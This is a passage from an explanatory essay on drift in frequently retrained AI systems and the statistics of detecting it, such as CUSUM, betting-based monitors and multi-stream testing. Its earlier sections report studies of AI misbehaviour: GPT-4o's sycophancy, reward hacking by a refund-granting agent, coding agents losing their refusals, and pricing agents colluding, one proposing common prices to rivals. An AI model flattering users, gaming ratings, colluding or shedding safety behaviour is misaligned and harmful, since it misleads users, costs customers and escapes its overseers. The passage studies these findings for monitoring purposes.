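The argument works best for faults that users notice at once and dislike, and is weaker for faults that surface later. In a live comparison, edits by an updated Composer 1.5 stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than its predecessor's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are probably real improvements, but both measures can miss faults, because an edit with a hidden security hole also stays in the code and a user who has given up sends no follow-up.

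Slower updates would not necessarily reduce drift. The method, like Tab's, needs data from the current checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it stops being useful. Short cycles reduce this cause of drift but leave overseers less time to find the others.

### When users reward the fault

Cursor's argument is weakest for faults that users like. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened.

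The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so in the terms used above, a thumbs-up contains an error $E$ that grows with flattery.

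The checks before release did not correct for this. Automated tests looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch anyway because of the positive signals from users. Because the user trial relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, a model trained to please users could be expected to pass it.

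OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the early signs over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At its 2025 pace, Tab would have gone through 36 to 48 checkpoints in the three days between the full release and the start of the rollback.

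In defence of Cursor's argument, users' feedback also helped to expose the fault within days. This suggests that the time over which people judge matters more than whether they are real users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A person can enjoy a flattering answer and still distrust the product by the end of the week, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. Sycophancy also outlived that update and is not confined to OpenAI. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two exceptions in its findings.

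### When decisions change the data

So far the users' preferences have stayed fixed while the model changed. But a system that acts on people also changes what they do next, and then trains on the result. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

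Their simplest example is a biased coin, which translates easily into video recommendations. A platform has two equally large groups of viewers, football fans ($x = 1$) and everyone else ($x = -1$). Its model predicts that a viewer will click on a football video with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The true probability is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

Here $\mu$ is the underlying difference in taste, and $\varepsilon$ is the effect of the prediction itself, since the platform displays a video more prominently to people it expects to click. Each retraining fits the model to the latest clicks, so the new $\theta$ equals $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and a first model that knows nothing, the figures for fans are:

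| Retrainings so far | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Limit | 75% | 75% |

At the limit, the model is what Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively stable*. It is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find a perfect match, but nothing in the current data would show that five of the 75 percentage points exist only because of the model. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares such stable points to echo chambers.

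A stable model can still fall short of the optimum, even by its own measure. The average squared error at the stable point is 0.1875, but it would fall to about 0.183 if the model predicted that 83% of fans would click (the optimum is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or one third). That prediction would be too high, because only about 77% would click, but more lopsided behaviour is easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the inaccuracy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the model to people as they are, from *steering*, which moves people to where the model does better, and either can lower the error rate.

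Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges when the strength of the data's response to changes in the model, $\varepsilon$, is less than $\gamma/\beta$. Here $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and $\beta$ measures how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. In the football example, each round of retraining shrinks the gap to the stable point to a fifth of its previous size. When the response is strong, the model can swing back and forth indefinitely. For example, if a traffic app predicts a clear road, drivers crowd onto it. The retrained app then predicts a jam, so drivers stay away and the road is clear again. Retraining more often would make the predictions swing faster, not settle.

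Viewers remember what they have watched, so they may respond differently to an old model when it is restored. The basic theory does not account for this, because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data.

Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. The shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so reduces the crashes it predicts. They worry about systems that improve their scores by changing people instead of predicting them better, as the designers intended. A news recommender might cause covariate shift by driving away moderate readers, whose clicks are hard to predict. It might also cause concept shift by changing what the remaining readers believe and like.

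Krueger and colleagues built a minimal test of when a learning algorithm will make its own future task easier. The task is to predict two random numbers that average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest average error at the current step. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each prediction only to the error at the current step. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several copies of the algorithm in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. With this loop, the algorithm often failed the test. Copies that had made their future task easier had lower errors by the time the loop compared them, so it selected them, even though the error measure had not changed.

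In a simulated news service, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The simulation included such changes by design, so it shows that selection can amplify them, but not how large they are on any real platform. Rotating the copies among separate environments, so that none benefits from its own influence, worked as a remedy in the minimal tests but not in the news simulation. The result matters for companies that update often, because a team that keeps whichever version performed best that month is running an outer loop by hand.

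### Agents that lose their safety behaviour

Agents that improve themselves at ordinary tasks may become less safe as a side effect. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this for changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those notes in its prompt. Adding the notes lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%.

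The workflow experiment started with an agent that answered coding questions in one step. A search procedure revised the workflow over 20 rounds and kept the version that solved the most problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from an already low 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow, which looked innocuous, generated three answers independently and combined them into one, favouring the most detailed. The most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most harmful.

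Two longer experiments show that the loss can be gradual or sudden. In one, a model trained itself by inventing and solving coding problems. Its safety score, measured every 10 steps over 200 steps of training, drifted downwards, even though such training data need not contain anything harmful. The other simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past cases and ratings. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings, a form of reward hacking that involved no training. The timing is rough because each measurement used only ten test questions, but a weekly audit could easily miss such a collapse for days.

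The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift because they show that agents vetted tools poorly, but not that they had once vetted them better. Agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and even the best one refused only 7.3% of outside programs that contained hidden malicious code.

Simple remedies recovered part of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. A round of safety training after the self-training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training. These results come from benchmarks and simulated conversations, so they are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do harm. They do show that a safety test of the original agent doesn't establish that it is still safe after accumulating notes, so a reviewer who approves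 the model without examining its memory could miss the change.

### Separately acceptable, jointly harmful

The failures described so far could be found by examining one system closely enough, but some failures arise only when systems interact. Pricing is the most studied example.

Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other it earns 15 that day, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn 6 a day from then on. Let a profit tomorrow count $\delta$ times as much as the same profit today. Keeping the high price pays when

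$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 15 + \frac{6\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds for any $\delta$ of at least 5/9. A program that resets its price every minute hardly discounts the next minute at all, so the condition is easy to meet. No agreement is necessary, only the expectation that a price cut will be answered.

Programs can find such strategies by themselves, though economists long doubted it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two sellers set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each action has proved in each situation. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. Their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other also charged low prices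 for a while, and both then gradually returned to the high level. When the programs were set to maximise only immediate profit, so that future retaliation could not deter them, most of the extra profit disappeared.

Each program followed its owner's instruction to maximise profit. An auditor examining one program would find no instruction to collude and no message to a competitor. Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements.

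Calvano and colleagues stressed as a weakness that their programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle in a typical setting. That is more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about ten days at one price a second. Language models avoid this delay because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of GPT-4 agents in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a program. Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level.

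Innocent-looking wording in the prompts had a large effect on prices and profits. One prompt repeated its emphasis on profit, and the agents' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Another prompt, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Those agents then raised their prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, which is evidence that the concern about price wars in the plans affects pricing. The main results held in later tests with GPT-5.2.

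These agents could communicate only through prices, but agents that have other channels may use them. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated vending business run by the firm Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked."

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a financial market in which speculating programs are given an asset's true value and learn how to trade on it. As a group, they profit most if each trades cautiously, because aggressive trading moves the price and reveals their information. In calm markets, the programs learned to punish aggression, much as Calvano and colleagues' sellers punished price cuts. In noisy markets, they learned no such strategy but still traded cautiously,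 because of a flaw in how they learned. An aggressive strategy has more variable results, so sooner or later it does badly several times in a row by chance. The program then abandons it and never collects the further results that would show it was profitable on average. Since all the programs share the flaw, they all earn more. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". An investigator looking for retaliation would find none, but other investors would still face less accurate prices and find it harder to trade.

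### How far the results carry to real markets

Part of the dispute is about the word "collusion." Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves deny any "agreement, communication, or intent." Whether there was an agreement matters in court, but it does not change what customers or other investors lose.

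The more serious objection is that the experiments are too tidy. Dou and colleagues gave every trader the same algorithm with the same settings and describe their work as a proof of concept. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
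| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents with models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened the effect, and with five sellers it nearly vanished. However, a larger and a smaller model coordinated almost as well as two equal ones, with the smaller following the larger. Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the pricing agents were of different kinds, so diversity is not a dependable safeguard.

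*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where high prices should be especially hard to sustain, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning algorithms ended up pricing competitively, including in 20 of the 21 pairings that left out one particular algorithm. Language models did so only in some set-ups. Agents that read the raw price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that read summaries and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from moved towards the competitive level.

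Field evidence is limited. Keppo and colleagues note that firms have used language models for pricing too recently to generate much public data. For older software, they cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. Softened competition would explain this pattern better than improved forecasting alone, which should help a station whatever its neighbours use. Fish and colleagues cite research in which firms that adopted AI pricing saw their markups grow faster, but better-informed pricing could produce that result without coordination. Together, the studies make joint overpricing plausible in markets with two or three similar sellers, and much less certain elsewhere.

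The same language model can price competitively in one set-up and not in another, which makes it hard to audit. Bichler and colleagues conclude that examining the prompt and the underlying model is not enough. A seller could switch from summaries to raw price histories in a routine software update, without retraining the model, and any resulting price rise would depend on what competitors were running that week. No single firm's logs would contain the whole cause, so someone would have to compare prices and software changes across the market.

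## How quickly can drift be detected?

Much drift shows up only in counts, such as a rise in the share of suggestions that break a program. Counts fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alert. The *false alarm rate* is how often the monitor raises an alert when nothing is wrong. The *detection delay* is the time, or the number of decisions, between a change and the alert it triggers. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, when factories began to chart the quality of their products, and they know fairly precisely how short the delay can be for a given false alarm rate.

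### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose engineers test a batch of outputs from every new checkpoint and raise an alarm if the failure rate is above normal at the usual 5% significance level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the first false alarm comes after 20 tests on average, which takes less than two days at 12 to 16 checkpoints a day. Even with one test a day, the chance of a year without a false alarm is $0.95^{365}$, or less than one in 100 million. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a fundamental trap because it affects people even when their model is perfectly stable.

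Pooling all the data and retesting after each addition doesn't help. The random error in the observed failure rate shrinks as data accumulate, but so does the test's margin for error, and the error is certain to exceed that margin eventually.

With a stricter level of 0.01% instead of 5%, the first false alarm at Tab's pace would take about two years, which may be acceptable. But each separate test ignores the data from earlier ones, so a small rise that would be obvious over ten batches can pass unnoticed in every one of them. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces this weakness to Walter Shewhart's control charts, which raised an alarm whenever a single observation fell outside fixed limits. E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence across observations instead.

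### CUSUM, step by step

Page's method from 1954 is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts from two descriptions of the data: $f_0$, the probabilities when all is well, and $f_1$, the probabilities after the change that the engineer wants to catch. Each observation $x$ receives a score, the *log-likelihood ratio*:

$$\ell(x) = \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The score is positive if the observation is more probable after the change than before. If the failure rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, a failure scores $\ln(0.002/0.001) \approx 0.693$, and a decision without a failure scores $\ln(0.998/0.999) \approx -0.001$.

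The monitor then keeps a running sum that can never fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

It raises an alarm when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold $b$. In normal operation, a thousand decisions contain one failure on average and change the sum by about $0.69 - 1.00 = -0.31$, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After the doubling, the same number of decisions contains two failures on average and adds about $1.39 - 1.00 = 0.39$, so the sum climbs.

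The reset at zero keeps the sum close to its starting point, no matter when a fault begins. Without it, a month of normal operation would lower the sum so much that a fault would take more than three weeks just to bring it back to zero.

CUSUM takes one addition and one comparison per decision, so it can keep up with almost any system, but someone must specify the change to look for in advance. The version above climbs on average only when the failure rate exceeds about 0.144%, so a lasting rise to 0.13% could go undetected for a long time. Engineers can run several CUSUMs at once, each tuned to a different change, but they then have to raise the thresholds to keep the same false alarm rate.

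### The limit on detection speed

How fast any monitor can work depends on how much evidence each observation carries. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures this as the average score per observation after the change:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x) \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

Its unit is the nat. In the example, $D = 0.002\ln(0.002/0.001) + 0.998\ln(0.998/0.999) \approx 0.000387$ nats per decision.

Now let $\gamma$ be the mean number of observations before a false alarm. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, the average delay in the worst case is at least about

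$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Lorden was the first to treat the problem in terms of the worst case, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He showed that CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case detection delay as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM with the right threshold is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at any false alarm rate. Both results assume independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change.

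*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that an alarm needs $\ln\gamma$ nats of evidence and that each observation after the change adds $D$ on average. Because of the logarithm, the delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), CUSUM's time to a false alarm grows like $e^b$ with the threshold $b$, but its delay grows only like $b$. In the example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 6,000 decisions to the delay, or 1.3 seconds of Tab's traffic.

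The divergence affects detection speed far more. When a language model begins to make something up, the signals studied in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* provide about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of one), about 9,000 times as much as one decision provides in the example. The theoretical minimum delay in that case is only a token or two. Rare failures give much weaker evidence, because nearly every decision looks the same before and after the change.

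### A worked example

Two monitors test for the same doubling. One automatically checks all of Tab's decisions, about 4,630 per second, and may raise one false alarm a month. The other uses the 480 decisions one human reviewer can label in a day, and may raise one false alarm a year.

| | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels before a false alarm, $\gamma$ | 12.2 billion | 175,200 |
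| Evidence needed, $\ln\gamma$ | 23.2 nats | 12.1 nats |
| Labels needed, $\ln\gamma / D$ | 60,000 | 31,200 |
| Delay by the formula | 13 seconds | 65 days |
| Delay with an exactly tuned threshold | 8 seconds | 17 days |

The human monitor needs half as many labels but takes over 400,000 times as long to collect them. The fault causes about 60 extra failures in 13 seconds and 26 million in 65 days. At its 2025 pace, Tab would have gone through 780 to 1,040 checkpoints in those 65 days.

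The last row checks the formula and shows that it is rough. Halme and Koivunen note that a threshold of $b = \ln\gamma$ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$. In this example that threshold is much more cautious than necessary, since the human monitor would raise a false alarm about once in 4,000 years instead of once a year. Lowering the threshold from 12.1 to about 3.9 brings the false alarms back to one a year and shortens the delay to 17 days, which would still span more than 200 checkpoints. This does not contradict Lorden, whose limit holds only as false alarms become extremely rare, but it makes the formula better for comparing monitors than for predicting when one will detect drift.

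The human monitor also works only if the fault lasts longer than the checkpoint that introduced it. During a single two-hour checkpoint, the reviewer sees 120 decisions, and the fault raises the expected number of failures among them from 0.12 to 0.24, a change too small for any statistical method to detect.

The automatic monitor depends on accurate labels. If the check wrongly flags 1% of good decisions, the flagged share rises only from about 1.1% to 1.2% when the true failure rate doubles. The evidence per decision falls to about a ninth, and the delay given by the formula grows from 13 seconds to about two minutes. That is still very fast, so for faults that a program can recognise, a crude automatic check on every decision detects drift sooner than a careful human check on a few hundred cases, but there are many faults that a program cannot recognise.

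### Betting that something is wrong

CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, but some will still occur. A company that has to retrain or withdraw a model after each alarm may want a stronger guarantee. *E-processes* can keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below a set limit, such as 5%, however long the monitor runs.

An e-process is easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the hypothesis that all is well. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler's wealth does not grow on average. In the example, each failure doubles the gambler's money and each clean decision multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, a loss of about 0.1%. At a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

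$$0.001 \times 2 + 0.999 \times \frac{0.998}{0.999} = 1$$

If the failure rate doubles, the wealth soon grows exponentially.

Ville's inequality states that such a gambler, starting with £1, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20 while the hypothesis is true. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at £20 would have more than £1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. An alarm set at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how often anyone checks.

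Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply the idea to any loss $z$ between 0 and 1. For a tolerated average loss $\epsilon$, the gambler's wealth is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \epsilon)\bigr)$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend on past results but not on the next one. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change, so it suits a system whose next form of drift is unpredictable. In tests on images, the betting monitor kept false alarms under control but took longer to detect drift than a simple running average of the loss, which raised too many false alarms.

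This delay is longer when the system has behaved well for a long time before the fault. In the failure-rate example, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth is CUSUM's sum without the reset, so it keeps falling during months of good behaviour. When the fault arrives, the gambler has to win back those losses before the monitor can raise an alarm. Timans and colleagues find that their monitor's worst-case delay grows with the time before the change. Setting the stakes from only recent observations can shorten the delay, but it makes false alarms more likely.

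Another remedy divides the initial £1 among many gamblers, one of whom starts at each observation. Farran gives the gambler who starts at observation $\tau$ a share of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$, and the shares add up to one. Gamblers who start later have smaller stakes, so the evidence they need grows by about $2\ln\tau$. After a month of Tab's traffic, this raises the requirement from 3 nats to about 49. A gambler who bets on exactly the right change needs about 28 seconds to collect that much evidence, so the stronger guarantee adds very little delay at this volume. After a year of human labels, the same calculation gives a delay of about 146 days.

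In practice, nobody knows in advance what change to look for. Farran's PITMonitor learns this from the data while checking *calibration*, that is, whether outcomes occur as often as the model predicts. Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. It raised false alarms in 3.8% of them, within its 5% target, and detected the change in the rest. The mean delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region of the data and spread in stages.

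An older method called ADWIN did better in all three cases, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 and a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Farran points out that ADWIN's guarantee covers only one window of data at a time, so the false alarm rate could be higher on a longer stream. That objection is fair, but ADWIN is still the best choice by this benchmark. Four of the other standard detectors raised false alarms in over 90% of the streams at their default settings, which is a stronger reason for caution.

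The betting idea also yields *confidence sequences*. A separate imaginary gambler bets against each possible failure rate, and the monitor discards every rate whose gambler has reached £20. The remaining rates form a range that, with 95% probability, contains the true rate at every moment of the monitoring, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for only one look at a sample of fixed size. The monitor raises an alarm when the whole range lies above the acceptable level.

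### A few true labels and many predicted ones

Human labels are reliable but slow, and a model can label thousands of outputs cheaply but makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered* monitoring combines them. If $n$ outputs have true labels and $N$ others have only predicted ones, the basic estimate of the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde z_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \tilde z_i)$$

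where $z$ is the loss according to the true label and $\tilde z$ the loss according to the predicted one. The second term corrects the labelling model's bias. Suppose the model marks 6% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs as failures. On 100 other outputs it marks 8 as failures, but people find only 5. The estimate is then 6% − 3% = 3%.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build a confidence sequence around this estimate and adjust how much the estimate relies on the predictions. They monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average loss passed its permitted limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that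 used only true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at step 450, which was 170 steps after the loss passed its limit, compared with 250 for the monitor that used only true labels.

The method's best property is that a bad labelling model slows detection but does not invalidate the false alarm guarantee, as long as the true labels come from a representative sample. The gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm.

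### Monitoring a model that adapts while in use

Most of these methods assume a fixed model. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that change their parameters with each new batch of unlabelled inputs. Tab learns from users' reactions instead, but the monitoring problem is similar because in both cases the model being monitored keeps changing.

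The monitor uses each model's uncertainty as a substitute for the missing labels. It keeps 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment, runs every updated model on them, and resets the threshold at which uncertainty indicates an error. The threshold must be reset because adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. With a fixed threshold, a model that became more confident in its mistakes would appear to be improving.

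Under severe image noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It raised no alarm on unchanged images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit. Schirmer and colleagues also made a model collapse by setting its learning rate too high, so that it gave every image the same label. The monitor soon flagged the collapse, even though it relied on the collapsed model's outputs.

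These results assume that the rate at which the uncertainty threshold wrongly flags good answers exceeds the original rate by no more than the rate at which it misses bad ones. The assumption held in nearly all the experiments, but checking it requires the labels that the method is meant to do without. For models that adapt only their last layer, uncertainty did not work as a signal, so the researchers had to find another. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, this label-free approach raised no alarm in the period when both monitors with true labels did.

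Both teams monitor the average loss since monitoring began, which is a poor choice for a system that runs for months. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a system's error rate is 5% for 30 days and then jumps to 15%. The average takes another 30 days to reach the limit. Overseers could restart the average regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so they would have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability of 5% or 20% among the restarts. An alarm on such an average also does not show which checkpoint is at fault.

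### When labels arrive late

True labels can also take a long time to arrive. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later, and doctors may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between a decision and its label the blind period. The full length of this period adds to the detection delay. If programmers typically discover a broken line of code after a week, Tab at its 2025 pace would have followed the responsible checkpoint with 84 to 112 new ones before the labels began to arrive.

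During the blind period, monitors can only use substitutes such as changes in the inputs or in the model's scores. Solozobov tested a combination of these on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial drift and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The combination detected every case in which the inputs drifted, whether or not the right answers also changed, but no case in which only the right answers changed. No refinement of the method could fix this, because without labels the data look the same as before. The renamed library function described earlier is one such case.

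Engineers can shorten the wait by using early outcomes. If a tenth of all failures normally come to light within an hour, they can compare the first-hour failure rate of recent decisions with that of earlier ones. Each decision then provides about a tenth as much evidence, so the automatic monitor in the worked example would need about two minutes of traffic plus an hour's wait, instead of 13 seconds plus a week. This works only if new faults surface on the same timetable as old ones. A security hole that nobody notices for a month would not affect the first-hour failure rate.

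### Slow drift and harmless change

Many monitoring systems use yesterday's or last week's data as their baseline, so slow drift moves the baseline too. Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% rises by 1% of its value each day, doubling in 70 days. A CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling climbs only when the rate is more than about 44% above the baseline. If the baseline is yesterday's rate, the sum would stay near zero throughout. If the baseline is fixed at the original 0.1%, the alarm would come within about five weeks.

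A similar problem affects methods that learn what is normal as they go. Farran warns that PITMonitor's signal fades as observations from after the change accumulate and start to look normal. PITMonitor therefore has a limited time to raise an alarm, and after a long stable period it may be too slow to do so.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault of raising alarms about harmless changes. Farran's monitor does this even when the model improves. Testing for a narrower kind of change can reduce such alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) does this for models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more borrowers refinance, and the model's predicted totals are wrong even if it still ranks the borrowers correctly. Xu's test takes the number of early repayments each month as given and calculates how probable it was, under the model's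 scores, that these particular loans would be the ones repaid. A rise in refinancing alone does not affect the result.

The test covers 1.3 million US mortgages. Xu first measured how much the accuracy of the model's ranking would vary from month to month if the link between scores and repayments never changed. Chance and the changing mix of loans reproduced 78% of the actual variance in the data used for development and 70% in later data, with wide margins of error. Most of the movement on an accuracy dashboard would therefore not have been evidence that the model had got worse. In the later data, which began in January 2016, the monitor of overall levels raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and a frozen copy. In April 2018, a separate monitor of the link signalled that it had weakened in the frozen model. A simple correction can fix the level, but a weaker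 link requires a review of the model.

Likewise, a monitor that tracked Tab's acceptance rate within each language would not raise an alarm during the influx of Rust programmers described earlier. The overall rate would still fall because more users would get poor suggestions, so "harmless" here means only that the checkpoint has not become worse.

Deliberate updates also complicate drift detection. One of Xu's alarms coincided with the first yearly retraining after monitoring began. In a system with 12 to 16 updates a day, engineers will be tempted to reset the baseline with each one, which would hide slow drift across updates. It seems safer to do this only for measures that are supposed to change, such as the number of suggestions, and to reset the baseline for measures of harm only when a person decides to.

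### A thousand monitors at once

Monitoring each language, customer or type of failure separately helps to find faults that don't show up in the overall figures. But 1,000 monitors that each raise one false alarm a year produce almost three a day between them, and staff who have to investigate that many will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes each monitor 1,000 times less prone to false alarms, so that the whole set produces one a year. By Lorden's formula, this adds $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats to the evidence required for each monitor to raise an alarm. If the 1,000 monitors share Tab's traffic equally, each receives fewer than five decisions per second, and the delay in detecting a doubled failure rate grows from 2.9 hours to 4.0. The extra hour is a moderate delay for a thousandfold reduction in false alarms, but it is most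 of the time that a checkpoint is in use.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes a procedure that shortens this delay. It ranks the monitors by evidence and lowers the threshold for flagging when several have high scores at once. In an experiment with 100 data streams, a stream needed a score of 800,000 to be flagged alone, but ten streams could be flagged together at 80,000 each. The delays below are the mean number of observations until the procedure had flagged 80% of the streams that changed.

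| Procedure | Chance of any false alarm when nothing changes | Delay if 10 streams change | Delay if 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors, no correction | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Bonferroni correction | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Ranked procedure | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The ranked procedure gives a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of flags that are false alarms, whereas Bonferroni limits the expected number of false alarms. Limiting the share is probably better for a team that wants most of its investigations to be worthwhile.

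Neither guarantee can hold forever. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that if a set of monitors has a finite average time to a false alarm, no limit on the share of false flags can hold at every moment. Even if nothing ever changes, a first flag will eventually come, and everything flagged at that moment will be false. They therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. The experiment above allowed 5% over 400 observations. Overseers of a system that runs indefinitely have to choose a period, and the guarantee covers only that period.

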